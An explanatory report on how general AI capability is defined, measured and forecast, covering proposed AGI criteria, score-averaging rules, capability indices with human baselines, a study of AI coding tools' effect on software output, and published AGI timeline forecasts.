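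Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures prove benchmarks exaggerate what AI systems can do. OpenAI's October figures imply a 50 per cent horizon of at most a few hours, while METR had already measured about 12 hours for a model released in February. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which automatically scored tests leave out. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and standards of success differ, and OpenAI's figures are its own estimates. Those figures also show the success rate on the shorter tasks doubling in seven months, so real work may be harder for agents but not impossible.

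### From code to released software

If agents do more of each step, companies should eventually produce more finished work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) looked for this among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40 per cent. Agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140 per cent, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180 per cent. The gain shrinks closer to the finished product, according to summaries by MIT Sloan and LeadDev.

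| Measure of output | Increase with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Commits | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain this by weak links. AI speeds up some steps, and the steps that people still do hold back the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard formula with equal weights for the two, output Y would depend on AI work A and human work H as follows:

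Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and H both start at 1 and A rises to 2.8, an increase of 180 per cent, Y rises by only 24 per cent. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by no more than 26 per cent. The equal weights are an assumption made here for illustration, but the example shows how a huge gain in one part of a job can produce a much smaller gain in the whole job.

Limits other than the AI's abilities could explain these results. A company may release software once a month however quickly its programmers write it. Reviewers have limited time, and customers may not want more software. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no rise in total use, which suggests that demand was a limit. An AI system that did everything its users asked could therefore produce the same figures. Releases are weak evidence about whether a system's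 abilities work together, and the 30 per cent is not a measure of AI capability.

The same defence does not work for the research projects. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did not have to wait for other people, had no release schedule and had money left over, but they still produced papers that the experts rejected. The need for human review can also depend on how reliable the AI is. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work OpenAI's agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that people must spend a lot of time correcting. If a company checks everything for this reason, human review is a bottleneck that a more reliable system would remove.

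The furniture maker could find out which kind of bottleneck it has. Suppose the system writes 60 contract memos a week and the manager has time to check 20. She could bring in two more people for a month, so that all 60 get checked, and count how many need changes each week. If 58 are fine, the bottleneck was her time, and she can safely check fewer. If 25 need correcting, the checkers are doing part of the job, and the bottleneck is that the system can't do it alone.

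## Proposed criteria for general capability

A company that uses an AI system to write memos can judge it by how many need correcting. A claim that the system is generally capable covers far more work than one company does, and there is no obvious way to check it. Any test requires deciding which tasks to include, which people to compare the system with, and how to turn dozens of scores into a verdict. Researchers have proposed several criteria since 2023, usually as definitions of AGI. These criteria differ so much on these choices that a system can meet one and fail another even when everyone agrees about what it can do.

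### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) rates AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A general system is Competent if it matches the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, Expert at the 90th percentile, Virtuoso at the 99th, and Superhuman if it does better than everyone. General systems below Competent are Emerging. The paper rates AlphaGo as a narrow Virtuoso system.

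The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists among the scheme's principles that a system should be judged by its capabilities rather than the processes that produce them. The levels therefore mainly test breadth. But a general system must also perform tasks the scheme calls metacognitive, such as learning new skills. A fixed collection of programs cannot do that, and Chollet's definition of intelligence is also about learning.

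*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reports that systems from about 2024 rated only as Emerging AGI. It is hard to say whether a model from 2026 belongs at a higher level, because the scheme sets standards but has no list of tasks for applying them.

The word "most" is also imprecise. If an evaluator lists 100 kinds of task, a system that matches skilled adults on 60 of them and is useless at the other 40 could qualify as Competent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme classifies every system as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality, based on the number and diversity of tasks a system has mastered. A system that had mastered 95 kinds of task could then rank above one that had mastered 60.

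### Ten domains of human ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten ability domains comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis of human test scores. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means the system is an AGI.

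| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. To test memory storage, for example, a user might ask for the grocery list from an earlier conversation, or check whether the system formats a balance sheet by a standard they discussed that week. To guard against contamination, graders should reword questions or use similar new ones.

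In August 2026, the project website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100 was unlikely within a year, but without newer scores we can't tell how close the leading models have come.

The total score mainly measures breadth. Some tests also require combining abilities, since following the plot of a film takes hearing, sight and working memory. The underlying theory places a general factor above the ten abilities, but the total score does not estimate that factor, so a high total would not show that one ability drives the others.

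Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions," in which a system uses a strength to cover a weakness. For example, a model that cannot store memories can reread a huge record of past work every time, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search the web. They think these workarounds create a brittle illusion of general ability. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, by contrast, tests the whole system with its built-in tools. If a contract system kept a searchable file of the manager's past corrections, the file might count as memory under DeepMind's framework but as a workaround for missing memory under that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

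### How the average decides the answer

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score a total of 90 across the ten domains with zero for memory storage. They compare this result to amnesia and recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

The total doesn't show the gap because it is an arithmetic mean, in which a high score in one domain offsets a low score in another. A geometric mean is the nth root of the product of the n scores, so a single zero makes it zero. Low scores reduce the harmonic mean even more. The table applies these rules, and the rule of taking the lowest score, to three imaginary systems.

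| Rule | Nine domains at 100, one at 0 | Nine at 100, one at 1 | All ten at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90 | 90.1 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 63.1 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 9.2 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 1 | 60 |

The first system is far ahead of the third by the arithmetic mean but far behind it by every other rule. The middle column shows how unstable the geometric mean is near zero, since one lucky answer in a hundred could raise it from 0 to 63.

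Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing a single rule by averaging over a range of them. For scores s₁ to sₙ, he calculates

AGI_p = ((1/n) × Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

This is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. His coherence score is the average of AGI_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's falls from 58 to 24. The 58 is an earlier figure for the 57 in the table above.

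The drop for GPT-5 depends heavily on how zero scores are handled. A single zero would make the result zero for every p of 0 or below, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Without this substitution, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0 rather than the 16 he reports. If the substitute were 1 point out of 100, the geometric mean would be about 39 and the coherence score about 36. Nobody could tell from a test whether a model's true score was 0 or 1, so the resulting 12-point difference in the coherence score has no basis in the model's abilities.

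Fourati also imagined a successor to GPT-5 that improved only in memory storage, from 0 to 30. This would add 3 points to the arithmetic mean, but by his formula it would raise the geometric mean from 16 to about 55. A developer judged by the geometric mean would therefore have a much stronger reason to work on memory than one judged by the arithmetic mean.

Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that the 24 it gives GPT-5 is closer than 58 to the model's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10 and 18 per cent for two versions. This is weak evidence, because his measure and ARC-AGI-2 assess different things, and a harder test would have produced lower scores for comparison.

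The name "coherence" can also mislead. Fourati describes the measure as capturing the integration of capabilities, but the formula uses only ten separate scores, so it measures balanced breadth and not whether a system can use its abilities together. Ten unconnected programs that each scored 100 in their own domain would have a coherence score of 100.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter rule. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use. A system reaches a given level only if its worst result in every family passes a threshold, so a high score on one test cannot make up for a failing score on another.

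Under a strict rule such as the geometric mean, a blind person would score near zero overall because she would score close to nothing on visual processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. A strict rule does suit a job that needs every ability on the list. A system that can't read Portuguese can't write a useful memo about a Portuguese contract, however good its arithmetic is. But the memo doesn't need musical judgement, so neither the average nor the lowest score across ten domains is a good guide to whether the system can write it.

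### Ten faculties and a human sample

Google DeepMind's 2026 proposal, by Burnell and colleagues, also has ten parts, but it compares AI systems with real people instead of giving a single total. Eight of its faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because they require several basic faculties at once.

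Evaluators would first test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers cannot train on them, and should vary in format and in how hard people find them. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. The evaluators would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. The result is a profile showing the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty.

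Burnell and colleagues consider a system significantly weak if it falls below the human median on any of the ten faculties, and they expect such a system to struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings. One that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

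The middle standard is hard to meet. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of the ten faculties has a correlation of 0.5, about the usual figure for human tests, only one person in 11 is above the median on all ten. The other ten people each have at least one faculty in the range the framework calls a significant weakness. A system could therefore fail this standard and still have a profile like most people's.

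Nobody has yet published results from the framework, and the profiles in the paper are for hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition lack good tests, and that many of the good tests for other faculties are public. So the framework cannot yet provide evidence about GPT-6 Astra or any other model.

Tests of the eight basic faculties measure breadth, and tests of the composite ones come closer to measuring composition. But the framework deliberately excludes how a system produces its answers, so even a perfect profile would not show whether the system has a shared ability. Such a profile also would not replace tests of whole jobs. Burnell and colleagues say that research still has to establish what a weakness in any one faculty means for practical work.

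### A cascade of evidence

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature* by four San Diego scholars, looks for increasingly demanding evidence, as people do when they judge one another, instead of a single decisive test. Johnson describes three tiers. The lowest is the level of the Turing test, with basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

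Chen and colleagues conclude that leading language models already meet the first two tiers. For the first, they cite a March 2025 experiment in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. They don't consider the third tier necessary, because few people meet it either.

Much of their argument is about what general intelligence does not require. It does not have to be perfect or cover every task, since no person's intelligence meets either standard. It does not need a human-like design or a body, and they mention that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. False statements do not rule it out, because people also have false memories. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as concluding that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent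 artificial systems exist.

Most people would fail Burnell and colleagues' middle standard, whereas the cascade has the advantage of requiring no more of a model than we require of a person. It tests breadth together with strong performance, and in that sense the conclusion seems fair given the evidence about current models.

Failure is much harder to define. If a model misread every price clause, a defender could reply that no person can do everything. The cascade has no list of tasks and no limit on such gaps, so it is unclear how many would be too many. Excusing such gaps is also less justified for models than for people, because an olympiad medal or a good exam result is weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's.

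*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical reply, objects that the comment switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Many people use "AGI" for something stronger, such as a system that can replace most workers, so a reader could accept that current models have broad, competent abilities and still reject the claim that AGI has arrived.

### The declarations of September 2026

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "AGI has arrived." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, speaking for himself, "I do think we're there." No test for AGI is generally accepted, so on 10 September AGI Society compared the evidence on Astra with a long list of published tests.

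Some of these tests are much older than language models, such as the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers cannot explain from the system's design. For both, AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Others include the Coffee Test, the Robot Student Test and the Employment Test, which, as their names suggest, require much more than answering questions.

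OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also reports 72.6 per cent on the computer workflows of OSWorld 2.0 and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model operates a computer from the command line. AGI Society treats results like these as evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but notes that nobody has tested Astra directly on other dimensions.

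The averaging rule makes little difference for these three scores, whose arithmetic mean is about 76 and geometric mean about 74. The rule matters when a score is near zero, but a company has little reason to publish such scores, so the choice of tests can matter more than the rule.

AGI Society also usefully distinguishes what one system can do from what a company can do with several. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. The proof would therefore be evidence of what OpenAI can do with several models, but not of Astra's own breadth. The same distinction applies to the cascade, because one model's olympiad medal and another's success in conversation do not show that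 any single system can do both.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, rejected Huang's claim. In 2022 he had defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's, according to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). In his reply to Huang, he referred to a more specific test he had proposed with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They would consider success on at least eight of its ten very different tasks strong evidence of generality.

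This test defines success in advance, which neither Huang nor Brockman did. It is lenient in that a system could score zero on two of the ten tasks and still pass, although the geometric mean of its scores would be zero. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which requires full marks in every domain, so a system could meet one of the criteria he has supported and fail the other.

### Is AGI a milestone at all?

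The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a separate objection in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that there is no capability threshold at which AI would suddenly transform the economy, so a company's announcement that it had crossed one would make little practical difference. A technology's economic effects depend on how people adopt it, which takes much longer than inventing it. We therefore cannot use a definition based on capabilities to predict when the effects will come, and we can apply a definition based on effects only after they have occurred.

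Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly say that for a general technology to change a whole society, it must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to complementary inventions. The study of GitHub developers fits this view, because the developers' releases rose much less than the amount of code they wrote.

The objection is convincing as advice to a business. The furniture maker should care about corrected memos, and nothing Huang says should change its plans. But the question of general capability is still worth asking, because a gradual change can be measured and its causes affect what we should expect next. A threshold can also matter because people have agreed that it will. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft considered AGI to be AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. They reject this as a measure of intelligence, since the iPhone has earned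 billions without being intelligent. But a contract that used such a figure would make it a milestone for the companies that signed it.

### Who chooses the tasks?

The frameworks use three different human standards: skilled adults, a well-educated adult, and a sample of people who finished secondary school. Suppose a system translates the Portuguese contract slightly worse than the median professional translator. It would fall short of Competent on that task by the first standard, but would rank near the top of a sample of adults in Britain, most of whom know no Portuguese. The examples in *A Definition of AGI* are specific to English, so a grader who followed them might not test the translation.

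*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level" has no clear meaning until we specify the terms of comparison. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed limit on resources. To compare an AI system with a human translator, for example, we would first have to decide whether the translator may use a dictionary, and for how long.

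An average such as the one Dhar and colleagues use can also depend largely on the weight given to each kind of task. Suppose a system scores 1 on routine questions and 0.2 on whole jobs. Its average is 0.92 if routine questions make up 90 per cent of the tasks, but 0.36 if they make up 20 per cent.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide important differences, since one system may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. They therefore propose to plot a system's success rate ψ(h) against task difficulty h and to measure how widely its successes are spread:

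S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, with generality Γ = 1/S

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks it succeeds at. A system that succeeds on easy tasks and then declines cleanly has a small spread and a high Γ, while one with scattered successes has a low Γ.

On its own, this measure can give strange results. A system that solves every task up to a difficulty of 1 and none beyond it has a Γ of about 3.5, while one that does the same up to a difficulty of 2 has a Γ of about 1.2. The second system appears less general, although it can do everything the first can and more. Γ is useful for detecting odd gaps, but only when comparing systems that reach about the same difficulty.

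*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against any definition based on performance, because evaluators would have to keep adding benchmarks forever. It applies this criticism to OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It argues instead for definitions based on learning, with speed of adaptation to new tasks as a natural measure. This avoids an endless list of familiar tasks, but evaluators still have to choose the new tasks, and a system might adapt quickly to games but slowly to contracts.

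The people who make these choices often have an interest in the result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes to examine who wrote a definition, what they stand to gain, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. A definition written by a company that would profit from it is less suitable as a public standard, though that does not make it wrong. Google DeepMind staff wrote two of the frameworks described here, and Google sells the kind of system these frameworks assess. The 2026 framework requires independent verification, which would remove part of this problem.

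The same paper used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test a common claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It found that the claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on levels, human ability profiles or efficient learning. The claim could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence that the systems replaced workers. One author did all the scoring, so others need to check these results, and newer models might change some of them. The claim's wording also makes its standard look stricter than it is, because mentioning "a well-educated adult" suggests the demanding test of ten domains when the claim only covers "many cognitive tasks".

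A criterion is more useful if it specifies beforehand what would count against a system. Under *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5's zero for memory storage is enough to show that it is not an AGI. In Google DeepMind's framework, a score below the human median on any faculty would show a weakness. A score of seven fails the Marcus–Brundage test, but the cascade has no defined failing result.

### Could a switchboard pass?

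The company with the forty-program assistant could try to meet these criteria by adding an excellent specialised program for every kind of test it can find out about, while the switchboard still never passes a result from one program to another. If the assistant could meet a criterion this way, that criterion would not distinguish it from a system with a shared ability or one that can combine its abilities.

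The company could write one program specifically for a test that needs several abilities, so a list of combined tasks offers little protection if the company knows what is on it. Evaluators could instead wait until the company has submitted its system, pick two faculties at random, and write a task in which the result of one feeds into the other. Ten faculties give 90 ordered pairs, and each pair allows any number of tasks. The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem in its questions about general AI by requiring a unified system, which excludes the switchboard by definition.

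| Criterion | What it mainly tests | Could the switchboard pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, at Competent | Breadth, with some learning of new skills | Probably on "most tasks", but not if the evaluator insists on new skills |
| Ten domains of human ability | Breadth, with a little composition | It could score highly, but would lose points where a later request depends on an earlier conversation |
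| Coherence score | Balanced breadth | It could score highly if it had a good program for every domain |
| A threshold in every family of tests | Breadth with a minimum standard | Yes, if every family had a good enough program |
| Ten faculties compared with a human sample | Breadth, with composition in two faculties | It could do well on many basic faculties, but private tasks for learning and the composite faculties would probably defeat it |
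| First two tiers of the cascade | Breadth with strong performance | Yes, if each program could read the whole conversation |
| Eight of ten varied tasks | Breadth | Yes, with eight sufficiently good programs |
| Chollet's efficiency of learning | Ability to acquire new skills | No, because its programs are fixed |

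## What integration means for forecasts

Two forecasters can agree about every test score and still disagree by years about when an AI system will take over the furniture maker's supplier contracts. The first believes that a single ability drives the scores, so she extrapolates a general index to predict the date. The second believes that developers pay to improve each skill separately, so he lists the skills the work requires, estimates how fast each is improving, and predicts the date when the last of them will be good enough.

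### Extending a single index

The first forecaster can use the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives it as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch AI reports that the highest index value has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year.

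Suppose a test of reading Finnish leases has a difficulty of 160 and an α of 0.1. If the best models have an index of 150, they should score σ(−1), or 27 per cent. If they gain 14 points in the next year, they should score σ(0.4), or 60 per cent. The forecaster needs an estimate of the test's difficulty, which has to come from the scores of at least a few models, but she doesn't need to know how much developers spend on making models better at reading leases.

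The intervals on the index depend on the curve Epoch chose to fit benchmark scores. On that curve, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent counts as one unit of α(C − D), and a rise from 27 to 88 per cent counts as three. *General capability* points out that other curves fit the scores just as well and would give different intervals. This may not matter much for the overall picture, since the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. A more serious problem is that people design benchmarks to distinguish the models of the day. If new tests cover a wider or narrower range of difficulty, the trend in the index can bend even when models are improving at the same rate as before. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing today's models than for forecasting what a model will be able to do in 2030.

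The second forecaster objects that if developers have to pay for every skill, the index is an average of the skills they have paid for so far. In that case, it will predict scores on leases only as long as developers keep paying for skills like lease reading at the same rate. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to how many kinds of task developers can cover this way, provided they have the data and computing power. To forecast scores on leases, he therefore also has to forecast spending on legal data.

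### Four axes and nine groups of people

A single index also fails when people are added to it. On one scale, a more capable test-taker should do better on every benchmark, yet most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and about as well as guessing on advanced science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which had already put human baselines on Epoch's scale, wanted more axes for this reason, and in September 2026 it published an index with four axes.

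In the new index, each test-taker m has four abilities, θ_m1 to θ_m4. Each benchmark b has four weights, a_b1 to a_b4, which are all positive and measure how much it draws on each ability. The expected score is

score(m, b) = g_b + (1 − g_b) × σ(a_b1θ_m1 + a_b2θ_m2 + a_b3θ_m3 + a_b4θ_m4 − d_b)

where d_b is the difficulty and g_b is the score that guessing would give, such as 0.25 on a test with four options. The test-takers include nine groups of people, from average members of the public to committees of experts. The lab estimated the values with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single best one. Epoch has since changed its own index in the same way, as Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains.

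In a table with a row for every test-taker and a column for every benchmark, only 6 per cent of the cells have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Many combinations of abilities and weights fit so few numbers equally well, so repeated runs of the estimation at first produced two different sets of axes. The lab then added two assumptions. The first fixes an order among the human groups, so that an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. With this assumption alone, the runs still produced different axes. The second is that each release in a family of models, such as Claude Opus, is likely to improve on the one before, by more when the gap between releases is longer, although the data can override this.

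When the lab made both assumptions, the runs produced the same set of axes, and the lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most. The table shows the lab's results as of the end of August, based on six of the ten final runs.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | The best models at the time | Projected dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, all abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, about level with skilled generalists | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
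| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology and other science questions, FrontierMath | Above every human group | All passed |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ | Unknown, because no frontier model has taken the tests that define it | No forecast |

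These dates come from extending the trend of the last year and a half in a straight line. Their margins are wide, and the last of the 95 per cent intervals ends in 2035. The second assumption also presupposes some of the progress that the lab wants to measure, though the lab mostly used models whose abilities can be estimated fairly well from their scores. The forecast came out just before GPT-6 Astra, whose results on the ARC-AGI-3 games could make the date in the first row earlier.

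The other four runs produced the same axes and explained the scores equally well, but placed people differently. On the agentic axis, they put the human groups 2.7 units lower on average, so AI systems would soon have passed all of them. On fluid intelligence, they put people 0.7 units higher, so the best models would still be below the average person. The same scores are compatible with two quite different accounts of how AI compares with people, and the lab's headline dates are based on the account that more runs produced.

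The likely reason is a lack of human data. The lab's list of human results has no scores for GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index or SWE-Bench Pro, the three benchmarks that define the agentic axis. It has one for OSWorld, where people unfamiliar with the software completed 72.4 per cent of the computer tasks. Its figure for committees of experts, 79.6 per cent on two professional tests, measures how often experts agreed with one another, not how well any committee did. So the forecast that AI will surpass such committees by mid-2027 rests mainly on the assumed ranking of the human groups.

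Even where AI systems have already outscored people, the comparison needs careful interpretation. People with or working towards doctorates in other subjects scored 22 per cent on GPQA Diamond, slightly worse than guessing. Chemists with doctorates scored 43 per cent on a chemistry test on which the best model scored 81. The lab concludes that scores on such tests depend more on recall across a whole field than on the ability to do science.

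The four axes predicted held-out scores far better than a single axis did. This is evidence against the strictest version of the "deep" world, in which only one ability matters. It is weaker evidence for separately trained skills, because four abilities are very few for so many benchmarks, and the second forecaster would have expected dozens.

### When strength cannot make up for weakness

The lab's equation adds the four weighted abilities, so a test-taker can make up for weakness in one with strength in another. Psychologists call such a model compensatory. In a non-compensatory model, a task requires every ability at once. The model gives each ability its own S-curve and multiplies the results.

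Suppose the furniture maker wants a system to manage all 200 supplier contracts for a year. The system needs agentic capability to keep the work on course for months, and fluid intelligence to interpret price clauses of a kind it has never met. Let x be the amount by which its agentic capability exceeds what the job requires, and y the same for fluid intelligence. A negative number means that it falls short. The chance of success is

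σ(x + y) if the abilities compensate

σ(x) × σ(y) if they do not

Two systems with the same total can then have very different prospects.

| System | x | y | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 4 | −1 | 95% | 26% |
| Balanced | 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 67% |

The choice of model affects the date even more. Suppose today's best system has an x of 0 and a y of −2, and that agentic capability improves by 2 units a year and fluid intelligence by 1. The company will hand over the contracts when the chance of success reaches 80 per cent. That takes about 14 months by the compensatory formula and about 41 by the other formula. If developers double the rate of progress in agentic capability, the first figure falls to 8 months, but the second stays at about 41 because fluid intelligence is the limiting skill.

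The lab tried a non-compensatory version of its index, but the estimation did not converge on stable values. A version halfway between that and a compensatory index converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. The published index is therefore compensatory, and so are forecasts based on it.

This does not show that real jobs are compensatory too. The lab used average scores for whole benchmarks instead of answers to single questions, and adding abilities together describes such averages well. If half of a benchmark's questions need one ability and half need another, a model that is excellent at the first half gets a decent average however badly it does on the second. But a contract memo with excellent prose and the wrong figure does not have half the value of a correct one. The failure to converge may also come from the thin data. Once every model has plenty of some ability,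 the S-curve for that ability is nearly flat, and the scores contain almost no information about how much of it a task requires.

Experiments on combined tasks suggest that the weaker ability often limits performance. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, for example, models' scores on tasks that needed two abilities were usually close to or below the lower of their separate scores. In real work, a stronger ability can sometimes compensate for a weaker one. A system that is poor at interpreting an unfamiliar clause but good at managing a long job could test its reading against three years of old invoices, or recognise that its reading was uncertain and ask the purchasing manager. A sensible forecast for the furniture maker would be between 14 and 41 months, and closer to 41 if nobody was available to answer the system's questions.

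### What the forecasting questions ask for

Published forecasts of general AI are hard to compare, partly because their definitions of it require different degrees of integration. The best-known question is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). In late October 2026, about 1,800 forecasters gave a median date of 3 September 2027, with a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026 and a quarter after 1 November 2029. The median for a more demanding question, about the first general AI system, was 8 November 2030.

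An older version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, gives the criteria in full. One system must pass a Turing test, score at least 90 per cent on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT from images of the pages, and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. The system must also be unified, and "not simply be cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks". To show this, it should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while it plays.

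The switchboard with forty programs could not do this, because its game-playing program has no way to pass information about the game to its conversation program. The clause requires breadth and a little composition, but not a shared ability. One network that learned the four tasks separately would apparently qualify if it could also talk about them. An explanation isn't strong evidence of unity either, since Claude 3.5 HaikuOnce explained its own addition incorrectly. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote, so the forecast is partly about how they would interpret "unified".

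The question also requires a system to pass all four tests, so a perfect SAT score cannot make up for failure at the game. The date therefore depends on the hardest of the four tests and on whether anyone runs them all on one system. Oddly, a quarter of the probability falls on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated their predictions, or they may believe that an existing system qualifies but nobody has demonstrated it.

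The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with good records, sets a much higher standard. Its definition requires an AI system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The word "every" makes any forecast based on this definition very sensitive to integration. Suppose there are 100 such occupations, and each has a 95 per cent chance that AI will meet the standard by some year. If a single ability determines the result for all of them, the chance that AI meets the whole definition by that year is also 95 per cent. If the occupations are independent, it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Two experts could therefore agree about every occupation and still give very different dates for AGI because they disagree about integration. Metaculus's question is less sensitive because it has only four tests, which leaves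 far fewer ways to fall short than a list of all office jobs.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, accounts for integration in another way. In 2025, when it first forecast the arrival of a superhuman programmer, it estimated when AI would reach the top of a research engineering benchmark, then added time for the gaps between that benchmark and real work, such as handling large codebases and working without ready-made feedback. How much time to add depends on whether the gaps close at the same time. Three gaps that each take six months to close add 18 months if developers have to close them one after another, but only six if improvement in one ability closes all three.

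The group's newest forecasts, from November 2026, have much shorter timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes its prediction that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Its forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The biggest influence on the forecasts was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. thezvi agrees with moving the forecasts earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

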